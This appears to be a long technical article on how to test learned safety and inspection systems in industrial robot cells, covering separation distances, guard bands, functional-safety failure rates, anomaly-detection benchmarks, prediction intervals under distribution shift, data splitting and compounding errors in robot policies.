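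The worker at the bench is often less than a metre from the arm, so an arm that stopped whenever someone was near would stand still for much of the shift. Bricher and Müller avoid this by slowing their arm to the speed limits for each body part instead of stopping it. Their timings also indicate how much time an overcautious system loses. An arm that always moved slowly took 35.1 s for three screws, compared with 27.0 s when a laser scanner detected people and 22.8 s with the best camera method. They tested one person on one task and don't present the system as certified.

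An estimator's speed matters as well as its accuracy. Suppose engineers replace the cell's single network with an ensemble that halves $Z_d$ to 0.05 m but takes 0.1 s longer. In that time, the person moves another 16 cm at 1.6 m/s, and the arm moves another 10 cm. The required distance rises from 1.00 m to 1.21 m, even though the estimator is more accurate. A test that scores only accuracy on stored images would not measure the effect of this delay.

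Bricher and Müller measured a similar trade-off. They flashed a lamp to trigger each of four learned person detectors and timed how long the arm took to slow down. With the slowest detector this took up to 812 ms, during which a person could walk 1.30 m. With the fastest it took up to 305 ms, or 0.49 m. The slowest detector's depth error was 55 mm smaller (151 mm against 206 mm), but this offset only a small part of the extra 811 mm a person could walk during its longer delay. Even so, average production times with the two were almost the same. The fastest detector performed less well when parts of the body were hidden, which sometimes slowed the arm needlessly.

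The definition of $Z_d$ that Himmelsbach and colleagues reproduce doesn't include a probability. A sensor maker could set $Z_d$ to the error that 80% of measurements stay within, or 99.99% of them, and the resulting distances would differ greatly. Bricher and Müller built their upper error limits from average errors and standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one in six exceeds the average by more than one standard deviation, which is a weak limit for protecting a hand. The table of decisions should therefore specify the interval coverage the plant requires of $Z_d$.

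The values also change after installation. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which reaction takes 60 ms longer, the brakes weaken and the sensing uncertainty grows by 0.10 m. The required distance rises by 0.96 m to about 2.86 m, and the weaker brakes account for 0.70 m of that increase. A person 2.0 m from the robot, who was just far enough away before, is now 0.86 m too close.

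ISO/TS 15066 also lets the controller use the measured speeds of the robot and person instead of fixed worst-case values. This shortens the required distance when the person stands still, but it adds another estimate that can be wrong. Baek (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity-based Optimization Methods for Robot Systems*, warns that a robot that underestimates the relative speed would keep moving fast and could severely injure someone.

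Himmelsbach and colleagues suggest a shorter distance for driverless vehicles than for people, since hitting a vehicle costs only money, and they use thermal cameras to tell the two apart. This would add a row to the table, because mistaking a person for a vehicle could cause a missed hazard, while the reverse error could cause a false stop.

### Guard bands around a tolerance

Inspectors use a comparable margin for measured parts. Suppose the parts that the arm inserts are pins with a maximum diameter of 20.020 mm, and the gauge has a standard uncertainty $u$ of 0.002 mm. If the plant accepts every pin that measures 20.020 mm or less, a pin that measures exactly 20.020 mm has an even chance of being too thick. JCGM therefore describes an acceptance limit inside the tolerance, with a guard band between the two. For a risk of at most 5%, the limit is

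$$A_U = T_U - 1.64\,u = 20.020 - 1.64 \times 0.002 \approx 20.0167 \text{ mm}$$

because 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.64 standard deviations above its mean. The 5% applies to a pin that measures exactly 20.0167 mm, and the risk is lower for thinner readings. A wider band of $2u$, the default in the standard ISO 14253-1, reduces the maximum risk to 2.3%.

This protection depends on the stated uncertainty being right. If the true standard uncertainty is 0.004 mm, the same guard band is only 0.82 standard deviations wide, and the risk at the acceptance limit is about 21%. The plant would not see this in its daily figures, because the gauge would still give plausible readings. If the plant knew the true uncertainty, it could lower the limit to 20.0134 mm, but it would then scrap more good pins. JCGM calls the chance of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the chance of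 rejecting a good one the producer's risk. A guard band like this one lowers the consumer's risk but raises the producer's risk.

The calculation assumes that the measurement errors follow a normal distribution, that the plant has corrected the known systematic errors, and that it knew little about the pin's diameter before measuring it. The last assumption is often wrong in a factory. If the lathe hardly ever makes a pin thicker than 20.010 mm, a reading of 20.0167 mm probably reflects measurement error and the pin is probably fine. If a worn tool makes many pins that are too thick, the risk is greater than 5%.

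The guard band's position inside or outside the tolerance limit depends on which error is worse. In another JCGM example, police measure speeds with a standard uncertainty of 2% and want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding before they issue a fine. Where the limit is 100 km/h, they should fine only drivers measured at about 107 km/h or more. This guard band lies outside the permitted range and protects the driver. The cell's hand detector needs the opposite choice, because an arm should stop unless there is good evidence that no hand is near.

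A learned estimate can't simply replace $u$ in this calculation. The conformal guarantee holds on average over all pins, but the guard band depends on the probability for pins that measure close to the acceptance limit. A test should therefore include many parts near that limit and report their error rate separately.

### Failure rates per hour

Safety standards limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously. ISO 13849-1 sorts the safety-related parts of control systems into five performance levels, from a to e, with e the strictest. Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour, and the risk assessment determines which level a machine needs. Robots that work alongside people commonly need level d, which covers rates of at least $10^{-7}$ but less than $10^{-6}$ per hour. The upper limit is equivalent to one dangerous failure in a million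 hours. A cell that runs 4,000 hours a year would take 250 years to run that long, so no plant can confirm the rate by observing its own cell.

A detector that misses one hand in 1,000 falls far short of level d. If the cell completes 120 episodes an hour and a hand is in reach in 0.1% of them, that is 0.12 hands an hour, of which the detector misses 0.00012. If each miss counts as a dangerous failure, this rate is 120 times the upper limit for level d. To meet that limit without another safeguard, the detector would have to miss fewer than one hand in 120,000. Most plants would do better to keep a conventional safeguard, such as a light curtain or a limit on the arm's force, and use the learned estimate to avoid unnecessary stops or catch problems earlier.

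A low failure rate isn't enough to achieve a performance level. ISO 13849-1 also requires a suitable control architecture, enough self-diagnosis, protection against faults that disable several parts at once, and measures against software errors. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* claims only that its design targets components capable of level e. It doesn't claim that level for the complete robot, or a validated failure rate for the robot's own reaction to a stop command. Buyers should check which of these claims a supplier is making.

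### A camera system with a stated failure rate

In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) try to reach the range for level d with cameras and learned networks. One network locates 13 of a person's joints in the images from two cameras, with an uncertainty for each, and the system combines the two views to calculate each joint's position in space. A second network uses the last two seconds of movement (50 poses) to predict the next 0.4 seconds (ten poses).

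The researchers then use split conformal prediction to put a sphere around every predicted joint. Each sphere's radius is the network's spread times a multiplier, which they set separately for each joint and time step. Their target coverage is 99.99%, compared with 80% for the nine housings. Before each small movement, a controller called SARA shield checks whether the movement or the braking that would follow it overlaps the space the person might occupy. If so, the robot skips the movement and follows the last braking path that passed the check.

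The main test used Human3.6M, a public dataset of recorded human movements. The researchers trained on five people, tested on a sixth, and used half of a seventh person's recordings to set the spheres. They compared their method with the assumption in ISO 13855, a standard for positioning safeguards, that a person can move at up to 2.0 m/s in any direction. To estimate the failure rate, they took the predictions in which at least one joint had left its sphere and placed them at random around a simulated robot 265 billion times. They then counted how often the robot touched the person even though the controller had judged the movement safe.

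| Method | Median volume of the sets | 95th percentile | Contacts | Upper bound on failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13855 speed assumption | 0.686 m³ | 3.244 m³ | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, threshold per joint and time step | 0.090 m³ | 0.651 m³ | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, one threshold for the whole prediction | 0.413 m³ | 6.352 m³ | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Network's own uncertainty, no conformal step | 0.011 m³ | 0.174 m³ | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

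The bound in the second row is the product of three numbers. The controller checks 900,000 movements an hour. At most 1.3% of predictions have a joint outside its sphere. For such a prediction, the probability of a contact is at most about 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹, allowing for sampling error in the count of four contacts. The product is 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, just inside the range for level d. The researchers report 99.999% confidence in this bound under their test conditions.

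The last row is the strongest argument for testing uncertainty estimates before using them. Without the conformal correction, the network's uncertainty was so overconfident that the bound was about one failure in 62 hours. The other rows show a choice between caution and efficiency. The spheres in the second row are 7.6 times smaller than those from the ISO assumption, but the bound on failures is almost six times higher. The researchers don't report how many false stops the smaller spheres would prevent, and a plant would need that number to decide whether the extra risk was worthwhile.

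The result depends heavily on the simulated workplace, where the person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour. The worker in the assembly cell might be in the robot's path for 23 minutes an hour. If contacts rose in proportion, the bound would be about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶, well outside level d. The researchers also removed all test movements faster than 2.0 m/s because the ISO assumption excludes them, but a worker who snatches at a falling part might move faster.

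The conformal guarantee requires exchangeability, which is doubtful when the held-out movements come from one person and the new ones from another. In the test, joints fell outside their spheres in 0.016% of cases, slightly above the 0.01% target. The method also assumes that exactly one person is present throughout, which would be false if a colleague walked up to the bench. The system has a single channel with no backup hardware, so the researchers acknowledge that it would need additions to meet the fault-tolerant architectures in ISO 13849-1.

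They also built a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs and replaces them with earlier predictions. It distinguished the usual images from pictures of tigers with an AUROC of 0.998, but removed only 2 of the 436 failed predictions in the main test. Those failures came from ordinary human movement, which the monitor was unlikely to flag, but they are the failures that could hurt someone. The monitor's two parts also take up about 45 of the system's 66 milliseconds of computing time, long enough for a person to walk another 7 cm.

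Finally, the researchers tried the system on a real robot arm. In every trial, the arm stopped before the person could reach it, but they don't say how many trials they ran.

### Learned safety functions in European law

Two European Union laws, the Machinery Regulation of 2023 and the AI Act of 2024, are relevant to a learned hand detector. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how they interact. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so guidance written before that summer may be out of date.

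The omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation, explains that this exempts machinery from the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems. In principle, a manufacturer no longer needs a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. A guide to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* adds that the protection moves elsewhere and that the European Commission must adopt delegated acts, which are detailed rules under an existing law.

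The Machinery Regulation covers software as well as hardware. The IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* notes that software can be a safety component, and that much depends on how the regulation treats "self-evolving" systems. A network that keeps learning at the bench is clearly self-evolving. Whether the term covers a network whose weights stay fixed after training is less clear, and a manufacturer should settle this early because the answer affects the assessment.

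In May, before the omnibus became law, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expected that manufacturers could rely on standards written for the AI Act until there are specific ones for machinery. Where no official European standard exists yet, the firm advises manufacturers to base the risk assessment on current technical standards and the state of science and technology. For the cell's hand detector, the manufacturer would have to justify both the tolerated miss rate and the test used to check it.

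## Taking test data from production lines

A manufacturer who has to justify a test needs data from a working line. Such data is hard to get because defects are rare and companies are reluctant to publish pictures of them. Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) give both reasons in *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, a comparison of inspection methods by engineers at the car-parts supplier Valeo and the chipmaker Intel. In a cell where 3% of assemblies are defective, a camera must photograph 10,000 assemblies to collect 300 defective ones. A particular defect, such as a hairline crack beside the hole, might appear in only three of them.

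Someone then has to label each picture as sound or defective. Two inspectors may disagree about a faint scratch, and either may overlook it. Baitieva and colleagues cite research from 1983 reporting that people miss up to 25% of certain types of defect. If inspectors label pictures of those defects as sound in a test set, each one that a network correctly flags counts as a false stop, and a network that repeats the inspectors' mistakes scores better.

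The line also changes while engineers collect the data. Weatherly and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge*, list worn tools, new batches of material, and changes in temperature, humidity and light as causes, so a test set from March may no longer represent the line in September.

Benchmark makers often avoid these problems by damaging sound objects by hand in a laboratory. According to Baitieva and colleagues, most recent datasets have only four or five types of defect, while a production line may have more than 20. But they also note that hundreds of laboratory defects may be more useful than a few production defects photographed from several sides.

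### Why a high AUROC may save little work

Most of these benchmarks test anomaly detectors, which are trained only on images of defect-free parts and give each new image an anomaly score. The best-known benchmark, MVTec AD (2019), covers 15 kinds of object and surface with defects made in a laboratory. The best published detectors reach AUROCs above 99.9% on it.

Baitieva and colleagues tested detectors on nine other datasets, six of which they class as real-world. One of these, VAD, contains 5,000 pictures of a single product. Besides the AUROC, they report the share of good parts that a detector passes when its alarm threshold is set so that it misses 2% of the bad parts. A plant could use this measure directly.

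| Detector | AUROC on VAD | Good parts passed when 2% of bad parts are missed |
|---|---|---|
| MMR | 87.6 | 27.6% |
| MSFlow | 84.4 | 26.6% |
| RD4AD | 84.7 | 20.1% |
| CSFlow | 82.2 | 17.1% |
| PatchCore | 88.0 | 16.5% |
| GLASS | 79.2 | 10.3% |
| SimpleNet | 69.7 | 5.3% |
| DRAEM | 57.7 | 1.8% |

PatchCore, which compares each patch of an image with stored patches from good parts, has the highest AUROC but ranks fifth on the second measure. GLASS, one of the detectors with a near-perfect score on MVTec AD, passes about one good part in ten. DRAEM does no better than random scoring, which would pass 2% of good parts.

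In the assembly cell, 970 of every 1,000 assemblies are sound. A detector with PatchCore's result would pass 160 of them and send the other 810 to the worker, along with nearly all of the 30 defective ones. A detector with MMR's result would pass 268 of the sound assemblies, leaving the worker 108 fewer to check, even though MMR's AUROC is slightly lower.

The two measures differ so much because the AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including those that miss half the defects, while the 2% limit depends on the few bad parts that look most normal. If three in 100 bad parts get almost the same score as perfect ones, the threshold has to be low enough to catch at least one of them, and the detector then flags most good parts too.

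This measure has the form recommended earlier for injuries, where the plant fixes a tolerated miss rate and then minimises false stops. Unlike a cost-weighted comparison of inspectors, it doesn't require prices. But it overstates performance, because the threshold is chosen using the test pictures themselves, whereas a plant has to choose one beforehand. It can also be unstable, because with 100 bad parts in the test, the result depends on the third-lowest alarm score among them, and one mislabelled picture could change it considerably.

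Baitieva and colleagues also criticise the common practice of checking a network on the test pictures after each pass over the training data and reporting the best result. A plant can't do this, because it doesn't have labels for next month's assemblies. The choice of when to stop training can greatly affect the score. On VAD, SimpleNet had an AUROC of 68.4 after a fixed 160 passes, but 82.5 when training was stopped early using pictures set aside from the training data. RD4AD gained only 2.2 points from the same change. Comparing a method that was stopped early with one that wasn't could therefore rank them wrongly.

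Another habit is to crop every picture to its centre. This removes false alarms from the edges but assumes that no defects occur there. Baitieva and colleagues switched cropping off for every method.

Training on defective parts and enlarging the pictures did little to improve the VAD results. Two methods that also learned from 1,000 pictures of defective parts passed 21.3% and 12.5% of good parts, no better than the best detectors in the table. Doubling the pictures' width and height raised the share of good parts that PatchCore passed from 16.5% to 21.0%, but lowered RD4AD's share from 20.1% to 8.8%. When the researchers replaced 16% of the training pictures of good parts with defective ones labelled as good, PatchCore's average share over three datasets fell from 37.0% to 26.8%.

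### Separating changed conditions from harder objects

Two newer benchmarks deliberately change the conditions. AeBAD, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, contains photographs of aero-engine blades. Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026) write in *NFAD* that its main part, AeBAD-S, has 521 training pictures of sound blades and 1,639 test pictures, some taken under the training conditions and the rest with a different background, lighting or viewpoint. MVTec AD 2, which Heckler-Kram and colleagues published in 2026, has eight kinds of product. According to Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) in *Reproducing INP-Former*, each kind appears under at least four lighting conditions, some defects lie at the edge of the picture, and part of the test set is hidden from developers.

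Detectors score much lower on AeBAD and MVTec AD 2 than on MVTec AD. *SPARC* (Han, Chu and colleagues, 2026) cites the AeBAD paper's finding that PatchCore's AUROC is 99.1 on MVTec AD but 71.0 on AeBAD-S. It also reports that a measure of how well a detector marks the defective area falls from 92.7% on MVTec AD to 53.8% on MVTec AD 2. INP-Former, a newer detector, has an AUROC of 99.7 on MVTec AD, but Liang and Osorio Rivera measured 63.4 on MVTec AD 2.

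These drops may not be due only to the changed conditions. As Han and colleagues point out, the benchmarks also differ in their products, defects, picture geometry and overall difficulty. For AeBAD, results from Baitieva and colleagues roughly separate the effect of changed conditions from these other differences, because they tested the same detectors on pictures taken under the training conditions and under changed ones. They also edited the pictures in three other datasets, including VAD, by adding blur, noise or shadows and by shifting the colours or the apparent camera position.

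| Detector | Three datasets, unedited | Same datasets, edited | AeBAD, training conditions | AeBAD, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 91.6 | 74.4 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| MMR | 91.2 | 65.2 | 84.8 | 81.8 |
| RD4AD | 90.7 | 48.6 | 80.7 | 77.0 |
| GLASS | 86.3 | 55.9 | 72.7 | 55.6 |

PatchCore's AUROC on AeBAD is only 71.9 under unchanged conditions, and it falls by another 1.6 points when conditions change. Most of its 28-point drop from MVTec AD must therefore come from the blades and their defects, though this estimate is approximate because the published scores come from different set-ups. Changed conditions can still reduce performance substantially, as GLASS lost 17 points. Han and colleagues also report substantial losses in controlled comparisons within the two benchmarks, from a new viewpoint in AeBAD and from unseen lighting in MVTec AD 2.

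The table also gives reason to doubt that edited pictures can substitute for real changes. Editing lowered RD4AD's score by 42 points, while changes to the real camera set-up lowered it by less than four. PatchCore was the best detector on edited pictures but came third on AeBAD's changed conditions, behind MMR and RD4AD. The products differ, so this doesn't prove that editing exaggerates every shift, but a plant that chose a detector by its resistance to edits could easily choose the wrong one. AeBAD's photographs are a curated shift too, with backgrounds, lights and viewpoints chosen for the dataset, so they don't indicate how often a blade factory would meet each one.

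To measure the effect of new lighting, a plant should photograph the same kinds of parts, with the same kinds of defects, under the old and new lamps. The difference between the scores on the two sets of photographs is the effect of the lamps, which can't be measured by comparison with another company's benchmark.

Settings chosen on an easy benchmark may also fail on a hard one. INP-Former describes each picture by a few typical patterns, six by default, and flags whatever doesn't fit them as a possible defect. Liang and Osorio Rivera found that scores on MVTec AD and another older benchmark rose up to about four to six patterns and then levelled off. On MVTec AD 2, a single pattern gave a higher AUROC than six (65.8 against 63.4) and marked defects better on the hidden test sets. They trained only once per setting, so the small difference in AUROC could be chance.

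### Gradual drift and recent progress

Neither benchmark covers slow change, such as a lamp that dims over months. Weatherly and Lin built a test for this from a dataset of pictures of magnetic tiles. They divided the dataset into ten steps and edited the pictures more strongly at each one. In one series they changed colour and brightness, in another they added blur, and in a third they rotated and warped the pictures. At every step, a detector could learn from newly edited pictures of tiles without defects. After the tenth step, they tested it on the conditions from all ten.

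Three detectors designed for gradual learning did poorly, with AUROCs between 48 and 58 in all three series. PatchCore, with stored examples from earlier steps, scored 83.6 for colour and 83.2 for blur. The researchers' own detector, DINOSaur, keeps a pretrained network fixed and stores a separate memory for each step. It scored 92.8 for colour and 89.1 for blur. Every detector was close to chance in the series with rotation and warping. At the threshold the researchers chose, DINOSaur found 86% of the defects in the colour series, 68% in the blur series and 5% in the rotation and warping series. A camera that slowly works loose could therefore be a bigger danger to an inspection station than a fading lamp.

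The drift in this test is still simulated, and it is simpler than real drift. Every step reuses the same dataset of tiles, so the test never includes a new batch of material. Each series contains one kind of change, which only gets stronger. At the start of each step, the detector also receives a set of pictures of tiles known to be sound, which a plant would have to pay someone to check. Weatherly and Lin list a continuous stream without marked steps as future work.

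Other researchers have since made detectors less sensitive to new conditions. SPARC, the method of Han and colleagues, uses up to eight pictures of parts from the new batch that have been verified as sound. For each small area of the picture, it finds how these parts differ from one another and removes those differences before scoring. This raised the AUROC on MVTec AD 2 and AeBAD-S by an average of 13.8 points across seven detectors. PatchCore's AUROC rose from 68.7 to 83.6 on MVTec AD 2, but only from 64.1 to 66.3 on AeBAD-S. On two benchmarks without a deliberate shift, the changes were small, with some scores rising and others falling.

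In the main experiment, the eight pictures used for the adjustment came from the test set, and other pictures of the same physical scenes could remain among those the researchers scored. When they removed those pictures, the gains shrank, though most stayed positive. A plant that tests such a method should likewise exclude from scoring every picture of the parts it used for the adjustment.

NFAD does not need pictures from the new conditions. Cao and colleagues change the lighting and background in training pictures of defect-free parts, record how the network's internal features change, and ignore changes in those directions when scoring pictures for defects. NFAD's AUROC on AeBAD-S is 91.0, compared with 84.6 for the best earlier method they list.

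| AeBAD-S condition | NFAD's AUROC |
|---|---|
| Same as in training | 90.6 |
| New background | 95.6 |
| New lighting | 91.7 |
| New viewpoint | 86.0 |

NFAD does better with a new background or new lighting than under the training conditions, so shift can't explain why it scores below the 99.0 it reaches on MVTec AD. The new viewpoint remains the hardest condition. These are large improvements, but the main results for both SPARC and NFAD are AUROCs and similar averages. A plant would still need to measure how many good parts they pass at a tolerable miss rate.

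### Numbers predicted outside the training range

Factories also predict quantities, such as the position of a hole or the wear of a tool, and need intervals for them. Researchers usually test these intervals by splitting a dataset at random. This makes the training and test cases exchangeable, so conformal methods should reach their target coverage even if they might fail when conditions in the factory change. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) compared random splits with more realistic ones in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. They tested 12 methods for making 95% intervals on seven public engineering datasets.

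For each dataset they chose a variable along which an engineer might go beyond the training data, such as temperature or speed. Without shift, they divided the cases at random. For a soft shift, they made high values rare in training but common in the test. In most datasets, a case went into the training data with probability

$$P(\text{training} \mid v) = \frac{1}{1+e^{1.5\,z(v)}}$$

where $z(v)$ is the number of standard deviations by which the variable $v$ exceeds its average. An average case has a 50% chance of being in the training data, a case one standard deviation higher has 18%, and a case two higher has 5%. For a hard shift, they put everything up to a threshold into training and tested only on what lay beyond it, or moved to a new fault or season.

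| Dataset | Origin | Training cases | Hard-shift test cases | Growth of typical prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | Measurements | Up to 28 days old | Older | 3.6 times |
| Heating of buildings | Simulation | Up to 25% glazing | 40% glazing | 5.6 times |
| Power plant output | Measurements | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% | 1.4 times |
| Yacht resistance | Towing tank | Lower speeds | Higher speeds | 70 times |
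| Naval turbine wear | Simulation | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots | 14 times |
| Aircraft engine life | Simulation | Compressor fault | Compressor and fan faults | 1.4 times |
| Air-quality sensor | Field use | Before December 2004 | From December 2004 | 2 times |

On the random splits, the four conformal methods had interval coverage of at least 0.946 on every dataset, against a target of 0.95. Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always give an interval had mean interval coverage between 0.40 and 0.75. The next table shows seven of the 12 methods. Width is the average interval width as a share of the predicted quantity's full range.

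| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst group | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Split conformal on decision trees | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
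| NGBoost (decision trees) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Weighted conformal | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 where it answered | 0.36 |

Results under soft shift look tolerable on average but are worse for some groups. The ensemble's intervals contained the truth in 91% of cases overall but only 81% in the worst group. In three of the datasets, the groups are bands of the shift variable, so the worst group is made up of the cases furthest from the training data, where an engineer needs the interval most.

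### Three ways for intervals to fail

Methods based on decision trees fail on cases outside the training data because their predictions stop changing at its edge. A tree sorts cases by thresholds, such as whether the glazing exceeds 20%, so increasing the glazing beyond the last threshold doesn't change the prediction. In the heating data, two tree-based methods predicted 22.8 kWh per square metre for buildings with 40% glazing, the value they had learned at 25%, but the actual average was 25.4. Their intervals didn't move either, and contained only 2% to 4% of the actual values. Conformal prediction couldn't fix this because it widened the intervals by an amount that suited the old cases.

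A Gaussian process's intervals widen as cases get further from the training data. How fast they widen depends on a function called the kernel, which sets how similar the answers should be for similar inputs. With one standard kernel, the intervals for the naval turbines always contained the true value, but they were twice as wide as the whole range of possible values. Choosing kernels using the training data lowered coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, from 1 to 0.80 for the turbines and raised it from 0.08 to 0.48 for the heating data. The training data can't show which kernel is right for a region they don't cover.

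Ensembles had a milder problem. Their intervals were too narrow, but the spread between the five networks was generally larger where the error was larger, so it still helped to identify the risky cases. Multiplying every spread by a constant might fix this if the plant had some measurements from the new conditions to fit the constant on. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a constant fitted on old data would be enough.

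Careful tuning on the old data did not protect against hard shift. Settings that improved the intervals on training data set aside for checking also tended to improve them in the test without shift and under soft shift, but under hard shift there was almost no relation (a rank correlation of 0.04). The researchers also found no systematic difference in how the 11 methods ranked, although with only seven datasets the test had little power to detect one. A plant therefore can't pick a safe method from this comparison and skip its own test.

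### A method that defers

The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, can defer. Ordinary conformal prediction gives every held-out case equal weight. The weighted version gives more weight to held-out cases that resemble the new conditions, and also gives some to the new case, whose error is unknown. If the new case has more than 5% of the total weight, the held-out cases have less than the 95% needed for a finite interval, so the method returns an infinite one, which amounts to deferring.

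Under hard shift, the method deferred in 85% of cases on average, and in 98% on the five datasets where the test values lay outside the training range. Deferring was right because the old data contained no evidence about those cases, but it didn't make the method completely safe. For old concrete, the method answered only 3% of cases, about eight per run, and a third of the intervals it gave were wrong.

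Under soft shift, it deferred mainly because the weights left too few useful cases. The effective number of held-out cases is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of case $j$. If 100 cases have equal weights, the number is 100, but if ten of them share all the weight, it is ten. It was only 12 for the heating data, and the method deferred in 54% of cases. Better estimates of the weights would not have helped. On the six datasets where the researchers knew the exact weights, using them increased deferrals slightly, from 26% to 28%.

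A check on the inputs can also miss a shift. In the air-quality data, at most 1.6% of the winter values of any one input lay outside the earlier range, but the relation between the sensor's response and the true pollution level had changed. From December to March, the monthly interval coverage of the Gaussian process was between 0.69 and 0.74. Coverage fell as soon as the winter period began, and tests on the preceding months had not indicated that it would. The best signal was the prediction error, which plants can monitor only if they keep taking some reference measurements.

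None of the study's data comes from a factory line. Three of the datasets are simulations, and only the air-quality sensor was used in the field over time. Some results rest on few cases, such as the 88 fast yacht runs. Each dataset has one shift variable and one threshold, and the researchers repeated each experiment only five times. The exact percentages therefore won't transfer to an assembly cell, but decision trees should still freeze there because of how they work.

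### How to split a plant's own records

Lawal and colleagues also measured how a careless split affects prediction intervals. The aircraft-engine data contain many rows per engine, one for each flight cycle. When they chose held-out rows at random, rows from the same engine ended up in both the training and held-out data. The held-out rows were therefore easier to predict than rows from a new engine, so the intervals came out too narrow. For split conformal prediction, interval coverage on new engines fell from 0.96 to 0.90, and from 0.90 to 0.78 in the worst band of remaining life. The intervals were about a quarter narrower, which made them look more precise.

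Photos of two housings from the same casting batch, taken a minute apart on an assembly line under the same lamp, are almost identical. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the network has practically seen the test case. A plant should therefore keep all records from the same machine, batch or period in the same set when it splits its data.

Suppose a plant has 26 weeks of records from four similar cells. It could train on cells A and B in weeks 1 to 12, set the thresholds on cell C in weeks 13 to 18, and use three test sets.

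| Test set | Machine | Batches and period | A poor result would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells A and B, weeks 19 to 26 | Known | New | Wear, new material or new light |
| Cell D, weeks 1 to 12 | New | Known | Differences between cameras, lamps or brackets |
| Cell D, weeks 19 to 26 | New | New | Either or both, as at a new installation |

No casting batch should cross the boundary between weeks 18 and 19. If one does, the plant can drop the batch or move the boundary. Twenty-six weeks of data also cover only half the year, so a test that ends in September provides no evidence about low winter sun or a heated hall.

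Testing on one new cell gives little evidence about other new cells, however many pictures it supplies. A conformal guarantee for a new machine requires the machines themselves to be exchangeable. With one error from each machine, engineers would need 19 machines for a finite 95% interval, just as they needed 19 housings before. Most plants don't have that many, so their engineers should claim only what they have tested, such as performance on cell D.

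The plant also needs to plan how it labels the data. Once a camera is making decisions, the worker checks only the assemblies it defers, and nobody learns about defects among those it passed. The plant can avoid this by running the camera for a few weeks without acting on its verdicts while the worker checks everything. A second inspector, who doesn't know the worker's verdicts, can then check a random sample to show how reliable the labels are. Rechecking only the assemblies on which the camera and the worker disagree would miss the errors they share.

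In the main test set, defects and difficult conditions should appear as often as they do on the production line. The simplest way to achieve this is to choose whole shifts at random and include every assembly from them, even those from Monday mornings and those with blurred pictures. Of 6,000 such assemblies, about 180 would be defective. If glare affects one assembly in 200, 30 would have glare, and probably only one of those would be defective. The set would be large enough to estimate the overall error rate but would have far too few assemblies with glare to judge the camera's performance on them.

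Rare cases therefore belong in a second set with its own results. In the earlier glare example, the camera's error rate on the line was 1.1%. If the engineers add 300 more pictures with glare to the natural set, the rate rises to 2.0%, which doesn't match any real week at the plant. If they keep the extra pictures separate, they can get a usable estimate of the error rate under glare and combine it with the true frequency of glare.

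The rare set can include customer returns, parts from the reject bin and defects that engineers make on purpose, as long as the report lists the deliberate defects separately from production defects. The engineers should choose cases by condition, such as glare, burrs or black coating, and not by whether the current camera got them wrong. Almost any other camera will look better on a set made up of the current camera's mistakes.

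## Taking test episodes from working robots

Engineers can try ten networks for the camera on one set of stored photographs of finished assemblies, because a network's output doesn't change the photographs. They can't test an arm's controller this way, because every movement of the arm changes the next picture. If the arm carries the pin 0.3 mm too far to the left, the controller has to choose its next movement from a picture that shows the pin there.

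Small errors can lead a robot arm into situations that its training data don't include. A dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, names compounding errors and distribution shift among the causes of unreliability in learned policies, the networks that turn what a robot senses into movements. In a simulation in *Affordance-based robot manipulation with flow matching*, a policy trained only on successful runs of pushing a T-shaped block struggled when the block was stuck in a corner.

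### How one bad step spoils an insertion

Suppose the cell's arm inserts a pin in 50 small steps, and its policy chooses each step from a new picture. The pin is close to its proper path in all the training pictures, and on such pictures the policy makes a serious mistake in one step out of 1,000. If engineers test the policy on recorded insertions, every picture shows the pin close to that path, whatever the policy would have done a step earlier. They will count, on average, 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 serious mistakes per insertion.

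On the real bench, a mistake at step 10 pushes the pin off its path, and the next 40 pictures look unlike anything in the training data. In the worst case, the policy gets all the remaining steps wrong too. The expected number of wrong steps per insertion is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{50}\left(1-0.999^{\,t}\right)\approx 1.25$$

which is 25 times the figure from the recordings. With 100 steps instead of 50, the count from recordings would double, but the count on the bench would nearly quadruple. A real arm usually does better than this because it can recover from some mistakes. How often it recovers is something engineers can learn only by letting it run.

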